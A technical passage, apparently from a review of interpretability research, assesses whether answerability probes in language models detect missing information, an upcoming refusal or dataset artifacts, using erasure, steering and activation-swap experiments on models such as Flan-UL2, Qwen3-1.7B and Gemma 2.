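Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates, $a$ and $c$, and that the log-odds of an abstention depend on them as follows:

$$m = 3a + 0c$$

If a coordinate $c$ is 1 for every unanswerable question and 0 for every answerable one, a probe that reads $c$ is always right, even if changing $c$ never changes the model's reply. Such a coordinate could arise as a by-product of other processing. For example, a model may track how closely a question's words match the passage because this helps it predict text, and the match may happen to correlate with answerability.

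There is evidence of such unused information in speech language models. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests models on naming a speaker's emotion. A probe could decode the emotion from a part of the hidden state that the model's output layer doesn't directly read. Replacing that part with the corresponding part from a matched recording with a different emotion changed the answers much less than replacing the part that the output layer does read.

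A model may use a signal that doesn't represent missing information. For example, the BERT model that Sen and Saffari trained on SQuAD 2.0 seems to have learned to abstain when a question contains a negation. Erasing all information about negation from its hidden states would presumably make it abstain less often, which would show that the negation signal affects the model's behaviour even though it is a dataset artifact. Interventions can therefore show that a model uses a signal, but a carefully chosen comparison is needed to show what the signal represents.

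### How erasure works

To erase a signal, a researcher collects hidden states from questions labelled answerable or unanswerable and finds how the two groups differ. The researcher then runs the model on new questions, removes that difference from the hidden state at the chosen layer and position, and lets the computation continue. If the model relied on the signal, it should now abstain less often on unanswerable questions.

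The simplest version deletes the component of each state along the difference-of-means direction. If $\hat v$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (\hat v^{\top}h)\,\hat v$$

This gives both classes the same mean along every coordinate. LEACE, a method published by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues in 2023, achieves the same result with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states. For two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, it amounts to

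$$h' = h-\frac{w^{\top}(h-\mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\,\delta, \qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0, \qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which this version assumes can be inverted. The vector $w$ works like a fitted linear classifier. It estimates how far a state lies towards the unanswerable class, and the formula moves the state back by that amount.

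Once the class means are equal, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the hidden state. LEACE guarantees this for the data used to fit it, but it holds only approximately for new questions. LEACE also leaves nonlinear information in place. If the two classes have the same mean but one is more spread out, a nonlinear classifier or the model's later layers can still partly separate them.

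Erasure also doesn't distinguish between missing information and a dataset artifact. In the invented example with a tidy cue, the class means differed by 2 on a feature for missing information and by 1 on the cue. Erasure reduces both differences to zero. If the model then abstains less, it may have been using either the feature or the cue.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this kind of test amnesic probing, because researchers make a model "forget" a property and see what it can no longer do. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the property mattered, since any damage to the hidden states could cause one. Researchers therefore usually remove the same number of random directions as a control. If this harms performance as much as removing the property does, the property had no special role.

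Deleting one random direction is a rather weak control for answerability, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions it removes on average only 1/4,096 of a state's squared length, or about 0.02%. The difference between two classes may account for much more. A fairer control would change the states as much as deleting the answerability direction does, or erase a different property of the questions, such as their length.

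### Erasing answerability from Flan-UL2

Slobodkin and colleagues applied LEACE to Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, using the ordinary prompt that doesn't mention unanswerable questions. They fitted LEACE to the model's last-layer states for their training questions, then used it to alter the state only while the model generated the first token of each reply. As in their earlier test of Flan-UL2, the model kept its three most probable replies.

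| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for abstaining, most probable reply | 50.1 | 31.2 |
| F1 for abstaining, any of the three replies | 65.4 | 32.7 |
| Answerable questions, exact match with the right answer (%) | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Answerable questions, word overlap with the right answer (F1) | 94.1 | 91.8 |

The exact-match scores for all questions and for answerable ones imply that the model abstained on about 33% of unanswerable questions before erasure and 18% after it. Erasure also removed most of the abstentions ranked just below the top answer, since counting an abstention in any of the three replies now raised F1 by only 1.5 points.

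The researchers conclude that the answerability signal influences the model's behaviour. Abstentions fell by almost half after the erasure, but the researchers report no random-removal control, so it isn't clear how much of that fall comes from general damage to the model. The erasure did at least some damage, because exact match on answerable questions fell by five points. The fall in abstentions was much larger, but abstentions may have been more fragile than ordinary answers. The paper also gives an exact-match score of 79.4% elsewhere for what appears to be the same model, dataset and number of replies without erasure. The 7.7-point gap between that score and 87.1% is larger than the drop caused by the erasure, and the paper doesn't explain it.

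The choice of layer is a bigger problem for the conclusion, because the last-layer state is close to the output. The model abstained on about a third of the unanswerable questions and almost none of the answerable ones, so the difference between the class means must partly reflect whether the response starts with "unanswerable" or with an answer. Removing that difference makes an abstention less likely, whatever led the model to abstain. Erasing the signal from a middle layer would be a better test, because the model would still have to turn the altered state into a decision.

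Training a new probe on the erased states of the test questions would also help show whether any of the signal remains. Slobodkin and colleagues plot these states but report no score for such a probe. LEACE was fitted on 800 examples with at least 4,096 coordinates each, so it may leave part of the signal in the test questions, and the remaining abstentions could depend on that part.

### How steering works

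Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of removing one:

$$h' = h+\alpha\hat v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the other way. If $m(h)$ is the log-odds of an abstention and $g$ is its gradient, which describes how $m$ responds to a small change in each coordinate, then for a small push

$$m(h+\alpha\hat v)\approx m(h)+\alpha\,g^{\top}\hat v$$

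Steering therefore measures how sensitive the model's replies are to a direction. How much the direction normally contributes also depends on how far unanswerable and answerable questions differ along it. If they typically differ by 2 units, adding 20 units can greatly change the replies even though a difference of 2 hardly affects them.

Steering can succeed even when a model doesn't normally make full use of the signal. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies audio models whose hidden states contain more information about a speaker's intonation than their answers reflect. Adding the difference between the mean states of two classes at a late layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, still moved the models towards the corresponding answer.

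### Steering with a direction for unanswerable questions

Lavi and colleagues used steering to choose the layer and position of their difference-of-means direction. They added each candidate to the hidden states of $K$ validation questions and calculated

$$\psi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the reply to question $i$ starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The prompt had told the model to reply with that word if the passage didn't contain the answer. Raising $p_i$ from 10% to 90%, for example, raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest $\psi$.

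They then scaled the chosen direction to length 1, multiplied it by $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, and let the model write full replies. GPT-4o mini classified the replies as answers or abstentions. The table gives the average abstention rate in percent.

| | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards abstaining ($\alpha=2$) | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Strongest push towards answering ($\alpha=-2$) | 19.4 | 2.0 |

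The researchers rightly describe this as strong evidence that the direction causally influences the decision to abstain. But the model abstained almost as often on questions that the passage answered as on questions that it didn't. Adding the direction could have made the model treat the answer as missing, or it could equally have made the model reply "unanswerable" whatever it had found in the passage.

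The second explanation is hard to exclude because of how the researchers selected the direction. The formula for $\psi$ doesn't depend on whether a question is answerable, so a candidate scored well if it made the model abstain on both kinds of question. The 95.2% abstention rate on answerable questions is roughly what the researchers selected for. They also seem to have measured abstention rates on the same validation questions they used for the selection, which may make the effect look somewhat stronger than it would on new questions.

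Some details favour a more interesting interpretation. Every candidate direction came from a contrast between unanswerable and answerable questions, and the selected direction also classified new questions well. It came from near the middle of each model, so adding it probably didn't just make the model output the word "unanswerable". At $\alpha=-2$, the model still abstained about 17 points more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so some information about answerability must have reached the reply by another route or remained after the direction was subtracted.

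Lavi and colleagues report no results for random directions, and they don't compare the size of the vector they add with the size of the hidden states. That comparison matters because hidden states vary widely in size between models. Kazei measured an average length, or norm, of 39 for the states he steered in Llama 3.2 3B, 326 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B. A vector of length 2 would be about 5% of the average norm in the Llama model and 0.1% in the Qwen model.

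Liu and colleagues tried another way to increase abstention. While a model reasons about a maths problem, their probe estimates after each segment whether the problem is unanswerable. If the probe's confidence is high enough, their system intervenes in the reasoning to reinforce the conclusion that the problem is unanswerable. An increase in abstentions would show that the probe is useful for triggering interventions, but not that the model uses the signal without them.

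### Pushing wrong answers towards refusal

Kazei's experiments on ConfabQA show how much a steering result can depend on what counts as a refusal. The main steering direction came from the probe that separates Qwen3-1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers to questions about events after its training cutoff.

Kazei added this direction once, at the last token of the prompt, after the model's final layer. The model then wrote the rest of its reply without intervention. He tested 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. The columns show how strongly he added the direction, as a multiple of the average norm, and the figures are percentages.

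| Original reply | Result | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| Wrong | Is a refusal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 17 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Opens like a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| Correct | Is still correct | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |

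A strong push made nearly all wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% of them became refusals. In one example, the model had named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. After the push, its reply began "As of 2024", like a typical refusal, and then named a different wrong director. With the strongest push, every originally correct reply opened like a refusal, but about half still gave the right answer.

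To test whether the push did anything beyond changing the opening, Kazei left the hidden states alone and forced the first word. Forcing "As" turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals and forcing "No" turned 27%, compared with 30% for the push. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply starts, and the rest follows from that start. But with only 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 30% runs from about 15% to 49%, so Kazei could have missed a moderate extra effect.

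#### Three ways to get the same refusals

Two other directions gave almost the same results. One was a sparse autoencoder feature associated with the opening "As". The other was a vector optimized to maximize the probability of refusal-like openings, using only the hidden states of wrong answers and no comparison with refusals. The table shows the percentage of openings each direction changed in a larger set of 201 wrong answers, and the percentage of the original 30 that became refusals.

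| | Opens like a refusal, push of 0.12 | Opens like a refusal, push of 0.3 | Is a refusal, push of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from the probe | 22 | 35 | 30 |
| Autoencoder feature | 40 | 91 | 27 |
| Direction fitted to the opening | 54 | 100 | 30 |

The direction with no information about which questions the model had refused was the most efficient at producing refusal-like openings. So a probe direction's ability to produce abstentions is weak evidence about what the probe detects.

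A probe that separates two classes well doesn't necessarily give a direction with a strong effect either. Kazei trained another probe on the states just before the final normalisation, the step in which the model rescales its last-layer state. This probe separated refusals from wrong answers with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the main probe. At a push of 0.9, its direction produced refusal-like openings on 41% of the held-out wrong answers, compared with 92% for the main probe's direction.

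#### Dose and random directions

The size of the push needs attention because of that final normalisation. If $r=\alpha/\lVert h\rVert$ is the push relative to the state's norm, the direction of the rescaled state is

$$\frac{h+\alpha\hat w}{\lVert h+\alpha\hat w\rVert}=\frac{\hat h+r\hat w}{\lVert \hat h+r\hat w\rVert}$$

where $\hat h$ is the original state scaled to length 1. Only the ratio $r$ matters. As it grows, the result approaches $\hat w$ itself, and the original state, with everything it encodes about the question, has less and less influence on the first word.

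In Kazei's measurements, the hidden states had an average cosine similarity with the direction of 0.36 for refusals and 0.10 for wrong answers. With a norm of about 1,640, the two groups are therefore roughly 430 units apart along the direction, or 0.26 times the norm. A push of 0.3 is close to this natural gap, and a push of 0.9 is more than three times the gap.

A push of −0.3 eliminated 18 of the 30 refusals. Kazei ran the same test with three random directions of equal length and with a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, and each changed at most one refusal. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the model relies on the signal when it refuses, because the push is small and the controls had almost no effect.

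The evidence for pushes towards refusal is more mixed. At a push of 0.9, the real direction made 97% of wrong answers begin like refusals, compared with at most 40% for the controls. But it turned only nine of the 30 wrong answers into refusals, compared with up to four for the controls, and that difference could be due to chance. At −1.2, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers, so a push larger than the state itself can change behaviour whatever its direction.

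Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B show the same danger. Kazei first pushed Gemma's states by about six times their norm, which turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. An equally hard push in the opposite direction also turned 40% into refusals. In a later test with a push of 0.31, the real direction produced 30% refusals and two random directions produced 3% to 7%, so Gemma seems to respond to the direction itself. Llama was tested on only 12 wrong answers, with pushes of up to eight times the norm. Strong pushes turned 75% of those answers into refusals in one direction and 83% in the other, which suggests that the size of the push alone caused the refusals.

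#### The correctness direction

Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B with the direction from its correctness probe, adding it at layer 18 of 28, where that probe was most accurate. With the strongest pushes either way, 80% to 83% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. A strong push either way corrected 17% of the originally wrong answers. Most of these corrections came from the same five questions, and one answer became correct at every strength both ways. Kazei's inspection suggests that the right answer was already almost available to the model in these cases.

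This null result is less informative than it may appear. A signal that the model knows a fact doesn't supply the fact, so we shouldn't expect steering along it to correct wrong answers. A better test of whether the model uses the signal is whether it refuses more often when steered toward "not knowing". Refusals did appear in up to 17% of cases, but they didn't become steadily more frequent as the steering got stronger. The probe had also barely beaten the text-only baselines on ConfabQA, so there may have been little internal signal to steer. Kazei notes that his result conflicts with Li and colleagues' (2023) finding that steering can make models more truthful, but their study used questions about common misconceptions and intervened on attention heads.

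### Swapping the signal within a matched pair

A more telling test takes the candidate signal from one member of a matched pair and puts it into the other. It adapts activation patching. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes this method, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt and save its activations on one of them. They then rerun the other version, replace some of its activations with the saved ones, and measure how the output changes.

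Replacing the whole hidden state at the last token isn't very informative near the end of the model. After a swap in the final layer, the model will start its reply exactly as it would have to the other prompt. To test a particular direction, the researcher should replace only the component along it. If $h_b$ is the state for the prompt under test and $h_s$ is the state for its partner, the new state is

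$$h_b' = h_b+\hat v\,\hat v^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

Only the component along $\hat v$ changes. The size of the change is realistic because it equals the existing difference between the two prompts.

The booking requests that say the dinner has moved "to" or "from" 14 March would make a good pair, because only the "from" version lacks the new date. Both contain a month name, so a swap between them can't transfer a signal for the presence of one. It may still transfer a signal for the word "from" unless some complete requests also use that word.

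If the component represents a missing detail, copying its value from the incomplete request into the complete one should make the model more likely to ask for the date, even though that request includes the date. The reverse swap should make the model more likely to book a table without asking. If the component represents a general tendency to decline, the first swap should produce a refusal that doesn't ask for anything in particular. If the model doesn't use the component, neither swap should have an effect.

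A single direction can indicate at most how strongly something seems to be missing. To test whether the model represents which detail is missing, a researcher could swap in a multidimensional component from each of two partners, one that lacks the date and one that lacks the number of guests. If the model does represent this, it should ask for the date after the first swap and the number of guests after the second. That result would be very hard to explain by a tendency to refuse, which would be the same in both cases.

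The cases that make answerability probes interesting are the hardest to test this way. If a model invents a date missing from the incomplete request, it behaves much as if the request had included one, so inserting the component from the complete request may not visibly change the reply. The researcher should therefore also measure the probability that the model asks a question or abstains, which can change even if the most probable reply doesn't. If that probability doesn't change either, the model may contain the signal but not use it in those cases.

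The whole experiment could be scored using the method in *PLOT* (2026), which compares a neural network with a simpler causal model of the same task. For each pair, the causal model predicts how the output should change after a swap, and the score is the share of pairs in which the network's output matches that prediction. For example, if the prediction for the booking requests is "asks for the missing detail" and the network does so in 85 of 100 swaps, the score is 85%. *PLOT* warns that a high score supports the proposed explanation only on the pairs tested and doesn't establish that the network exactly implements the causal model.

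None of the interventions by Slobodkin and colleagues, Lavi and colleagues or Kazei includes a swap within matched pairs, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one for answerability. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses a similar design to study how the cost of getting help affects whether a model asks for it. The researchers tested three small models on 512 questions, using layers chosen on 128 questions from a different benchmark. They swapped hidden states in both directions between two conditions and compared the effects with those of random changes of equal size. To check for errors in the procedure, they also replaced states with themselves, which should leave the output unchanged.

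An answerability experiment could use the same controls but should test several layers. In the study of emotion in speech, the information that the output layer doesn't directly read influenced the answer most in the middle layers. If the researchers had swapped it only near the end, they could have concluded that the model hardly used it.

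## Missing information or an upcoming refusal

Even if a model uses the signal a probe finds, that signal may be a readiness to abstain that has little to do with missing information. A model can decline a question because it mentions a recent date or an unfamiliar name. A probe that detected only the upcoming refusal would still score well on any dataset where the model tends to decline the unanswerable questions.

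### Four combinations of question and reply

A question can be answerable or unanswerable, and the model can answer it or abstain. The table shows how each combination should score on a probe that detects missing information and on one that detects an upcoming abstention.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | Gap: low. Abstention: low | Gap: low. Abstention: high |
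| Unanswerable question | Gap: high. Abstention: low | Gap: high. Abstention: high |

The explanations predict different probe scores only when the model answers an unanswerable question or declines an answerable one. To count as detecting missing information, a probe must give the unanswerable question a high score and the answerable one a low score in these cases.

This test needs a model that makes mistakes, because a model that always behaved correctly would produce neither kind of case. When Slobodkin and colleagues told Flan-UL2 that a SQuAD passage might not contain the answer, the model's replies reached an F1 of 92.3. The probe's F1 of 89.9 under the same prompt gives almost no evidence of what it detects, because a probe that only predicted the reply could have scored 92.3.

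Real probes may respond to both. A simple way to describe this is

$$s = g\,u + r\,a$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, $u$ is 1 for an unanswerable question and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if the model abstains and 0 otherwise. A probe that detects only gaps has $r=0$, and one that detects only coming abstentions has $g=0$. A dataset artifact raises $g$ just as missing information does, because both go with the label. The test can therefore count against a coming abstention, but it can't rule out an artifact.

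### Unanswerable questions that the model answers

In the 2023 experiment, the models rarely abstained on Natural Questions and MuSiQue under the ordinary prompt. The models' replies had F1 scores of 5.7 to 21.8, compared with 75.5 to 87.3 for the probes.

The clearest case is Flan-T5-xxl on Natural Questions, where the probe's F1 was 86.1. For a given F1 score $F$, recall is lowest when every flagged question is really unanswerable:

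$$R \ge \frac{F}{2-F} = \frac{0.861}{1.139} \approx 0.756$$

The probe therefore flagged at least 5,800 of the 7,719 unanswerable questions, while the model declined only about 230 of them. The model must have answered at least 5,600 of the flagged questions.

This rules out a probe that only predicts the reply, but not one that detects a weak tendency to abstain. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining are −2 for unanswerable questions and −6 for answerable ones, which correspond to probabilities of 12% and 0.2%. A model that always gives its most probable reply would then never abstain, but a probe that detected the log-odds would separate the questions perfectly.

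An artifact such as word overlap could also produce these results, because a probe can detect it whether or not the model answers.

In the plots of the hidden states, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The formula predicts this order if $g$ and $r$ are both positive, since answerable questions would score 0, unanswerable ones that the model answered $g$, and those it declined $g+r$. But a weak tendency to abstain would be enough to produce the same order. Answerable questions that the model declined would help to distinguish these explanations, but the plots leave them out. If those questions lay near the other answerable ones, a tendency to abstain would be a poor explanation.

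### Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware

An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced cases in all four cells. It used the 3,369 questions in SelfAware, and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The table gives the average score along a difference-of-means direction at layer 15, with the sign chosen so that higher scores mean "unanswerable". The number of questions is in brackets.

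| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | −1.43 (1,696) | −1.56 (641) |
| Unanswerable question | 1.82 (780) | 1.47 (252) |

The score tracks the label rather than the reply. It is 3.0 to 3.3 higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so $g$ is about 3. It is 0.1 to 0.4 lower for abstentions than for answers, so $r$ is slightly negative. The model abstained on 27% of the answerable questions and 24% of the unanswerable ones, so detecting its abstentions would have been almost useless for predicting the label. A linear probe at the same layer nevertheless predicted the label with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 97.4%.

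This is good evidence that the direction doesn't detect a coming abstention, but weak evidence that it detects missing information, because Wagner found that the words alone predict most of what a probe predicts on SelfAware. According to the experiment's write-up, the direction may track a related property, such as how plausible a question is. The write-up also suggests that the most extreme questions may be silly ones that invite a playful reply, which might explain why the questions the model answered scored slightly higher than those it declined.

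Many of the 641 abstentions on answerable questions may also have been sensible, because SelfAware supplies no passages and a question counts as answerable even if this model never learned the answer. A direction that detected missing facts should give some of the questions the model declined higher scores, but as a group they scored slightly lower than the ones it answered.

### A tendency to abstain that doesn't win

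Researchers can measure a tendency to abstain directly, without a probe. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, collected tokens that begin abstentions, such as the first token of "Don't know", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. Just before the reply, they compared the model's highest score for an answering token $c$ with its highest score for an abstaining token $a$:

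$$\Delta = \max_{c} z_c - \max_{a} z_a$$

The margin is positive when the most probable answering token is more probable than the most probable abstaining token. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining token.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of questions with no definitive answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model did. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin in favour of answering.

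The tendency to abstain therefore predicts the label fairly well even when the model answers, so the margin is a useful baseline for answerability probes, like a text classifier. A probe with an AUROC of 0.81 on these data might be detecting only the first word the model is about to write. Kamiński and colleagues report averages of 0.94 to 0.98 for their probes, which would be hard to explain this way, but they used different datasets and models.

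Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activations of a few model components. It was 12.2 points more accurate than the sign of the margin, and the improvement carried over to new benchmarks. This suggests that the model contains information about the label that doesn't fully reach the output. But some of the gain could come from the threshold, because the classifier learned from labelled questions while the margin's cutoff stayed at zero.

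Their explanation is that some components in earlier layers push towards answering, while others in later layers push towards abstaining but are often too weak to change the outcome. To find these components, they put an adjustable gate on each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP sublayer, which processes tokens separately. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding pressure to open or close every gate. They counted a component as promoting answers if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

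But amplifying the abstention components as much as a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions with a margin in favour of answering. The selection method may explain this, because a gate stays closed if its component pushes more strongly towards answering on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Such a component works against correct abstentions, so amplifying it shouldn't be expected to produce them. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that the model correctly detects missing information but other components outweigh that signal.

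### The words behind a refusal direction

A direction can also turn out to represent little more than the first word of a refusal. Kazei trained a probe to separate Qwen3-1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers on ConfabQA. He then examined which words its weight vector favours by treating the vector as a hidden state and passing it through the model's final steps:

$$\ell = W\,\mathrm{norm}(w)$$

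Here $w$ is the weight vector in the units of the hidden state, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W$ is the output matrix, with one row per token. Each entry of $\ell$ shows how strongly the direction favours one token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", including its Chinese equivalents, and the eleventh was "there". The model's refusals nearly always open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe was detecting that opening. This agrees with the steering results, where forcing the first word produced about as many refusals as adding the direction.

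The date in the question, rather than the model's lack of an answer, seems to trigger these refusals. Qwen3-1.7B gave 156 wrong answers and no refusals on questions about events before its training cutoff, but 246 wrong answers and 147 refusals on questions about later events. The dataset's design contributes to this pattern, because 330 of the questions about later events come from files written to elicit refusals.

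Some of the refusals don't admit that the model lacks the answer. When asked who starred in the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model replied that there was no such film as of its knowledge cutoff in 2023. The grader counted this denial as a refusal.

Evidence also suggests that a model can be partly inclined to refuse a question it goes on to answer. An autoencoder feature associated with the opening "As" was active on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Its average activation was 268 on refusals and 93 on wrong answers. An answerability probe could detect this weaker activity even when the model answers.

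A difference-of-means direction computed from the same refusals and wrong answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the probe's direction. Like the probe's direction, it favoured "as", but it also favoured words such as "current" and "present", so it seems to mix the upcoming refusal with the topic of recent events. An answerability direction could likewise mix a tendency to abstain with a dataset artifact.

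Kazei's probe was trained to predict refusals, so it's unsurprising that it found them. The result matters for answerability because the 2023 probes by Slobodkin and colleagues also used the last layer. It would be easy to check which words those probes favour. If they favoured "unanswerable" and similar words, they would probably be detecting a tendency to abstain. The check is less informative for a direction from a middle layer, because later layers can turn that direction into a refusal even if it doesn't resemble one yet.

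### Familiar names

When a question comes without a passage, a refusal may depend on whether the model recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* studies this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

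They then searched for autoencoder features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features worked for all four types of name. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the feature for known names in the 2B model, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown names.

These features affect refusals in the chat version of the model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B model refuse almost every question in the test. The researchers used a very large addition, about twice the size of the hidden state, although they compared it with ten random features. Their other test is more convincing because it adds nothing to the hidden state. They changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

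*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* and Kazei both describe a related mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model has a default tendency to refuse a question.
2. A familiar name activates features for known entities.
3. These features suppress the refusal, so the model attempts an answer.
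4. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate them, so the refusal goes ahead.

Refusal based on name recognition can fail because a model can recognise a name without having the particular fact. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are $2-5k$, where $k$ is 0 for an unknown name and 1 for a famous one. The model then refuses 88% of questions about unknown people and 5% of questions about famous ones. If someone asks what a famous player ate on his tenth birthday, the chance of a refusal is still 5%, and the model will probably make something up.

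*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* mentions a similar failure. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked even though this knowledge was wrong.

A probe that succeeds by detecting unfamiliar names would therefore also predict refusals, but it would miss facts the model doesn't know about a famous person. A researcher could test for this by pairing questions about the same person, such as when LeBron James was born and what he ate on his tenth birthday. Both questions use the same name, so its familiarity can't explain a difference in the probe's score.

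Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, attempts an answer by default and refuses only when something triggers a refusal. The model did not refuse any of the 156 earlier questions that it got wrong, which supports this view. He also searched 32,768 autoencoder features for one that marks wrong answers in general and found only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. This second result is weaker evidence because the autoencoder was trained on the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

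The evidence that Gemma 2 refuses by default is also inconclusive. In the 2B model, strengthening the known-name feature only slightly reduced refusals, while strengthening the unknown-name feature had a very large effect. These results fit a mechanism in which unfamiliar names trigger refusals at least as well as they fit one in which familiar names suppress them.

The default affects how to interpret a probe for refusals. The probe might mainly detect the absence of a familiar name in one model and a date after the training cutoff in another, and neither would be a general signal that information is missing.

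### Recognising a problem without refusing

Du and Hu tested whether a model can represent that a request has no valid answer, separately from its tendency to refuse. They used impossible maths and code problems, such as dividing by zero, so no information was missing. In eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible problems from possible ones with an average AUROC of 0.939.

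They compared this direction with one for refusing harmful requests, and the average cosine similarity was 0.087. They also built a direction from the models' own behaviour on impossible problems by contrasting replies that pointed out the problem with replies that answered anyway. Its average similarity to the original direction was 0.40. If the probe detected only the coming reply, this similarity should be near 1, but the behaviour direction came from few examples, so random error would also lower it.

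The low similarity to harmful-request refusals depends partly on the method. Du and Hu first removed the 100 directions along which the hidden states of possible problems varied most. With the full hidden states, the average similarity rose to 0.240 and the highest to 0.781. The direction for refusing harmful requests also separated impossible from possible maths problems with an average AUROC of 0.834, although it was built without maths problems. Du and Hu attribute this to topic, format and sentence structure. An ordinary probe on the full hidden state could pick up the same features.

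Du and Hu's strongest evidence that their method isn't detecting an upcoming refusal comes from base models, which haven't been trained to decline requests. In six base models, the method separated impossible from possible maths problems with an average AUROC of about 0.98. Those models may have learned from ordinary text that people sometimes decline to answer, but refusal training can't explain the result. Du and Hu also checked whether the method relied on prompt length. On another maths dataset where length didn't help predict the label, the AUROC was still 0.799.

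It is unclear how far this applies to missing information. Du and Hu also ran four chat models on pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions that shared a passage. Each model acknowledged that the passage lacked the answer in zero to four of its replies to about 50 unanswerable questions. These replies were too few to test whether subtracting the direction would remove them. Adding the direction when the questions were answerable had a weaker effect than in the best maths and code tests.

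Reasoning models also sometimes detect that a question leaves out essential information but answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Thinking detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill were 64.7% and 52.7%. If every abstention followed a detection, both models still gave a definite answer in about 18% of the cases where they had detected missing information. These figures don't show whether a probe would detect the missing information before the model starts to reason.

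Testing transfer between datasets is another way to tell whether a probe detects missing information or an upcoming refusal. A model should abstain when a maths problem lacks a quantity, when a passage lacks the answer, and when nobody can answer the question. If the model had the same tendency to abstain in all three cases and the probe detected it, the probe should transfer among them. Kamiński and colleagues claim robust transfer only between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, which is weak evidence against a shared tendency. But a model may be more inclined to abstain for one reason than another, and datasets with the same kind of gap may also share artifacts. In conversations where the user supplies details over several turns, their probe was no better than a classifier based on the user's words at predicting whether the request was answerable.

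A cleaner test for passages could be to train a probe on a base model, using matched passages that do or don't contain the answer, and then apply it unchanged to the chat version. If the probe still scored incomplete passages high when the chat model answered, and complete passages low when the chat model declined, neither a trained refusal nor the wording of the question could easily explain the probe's success.
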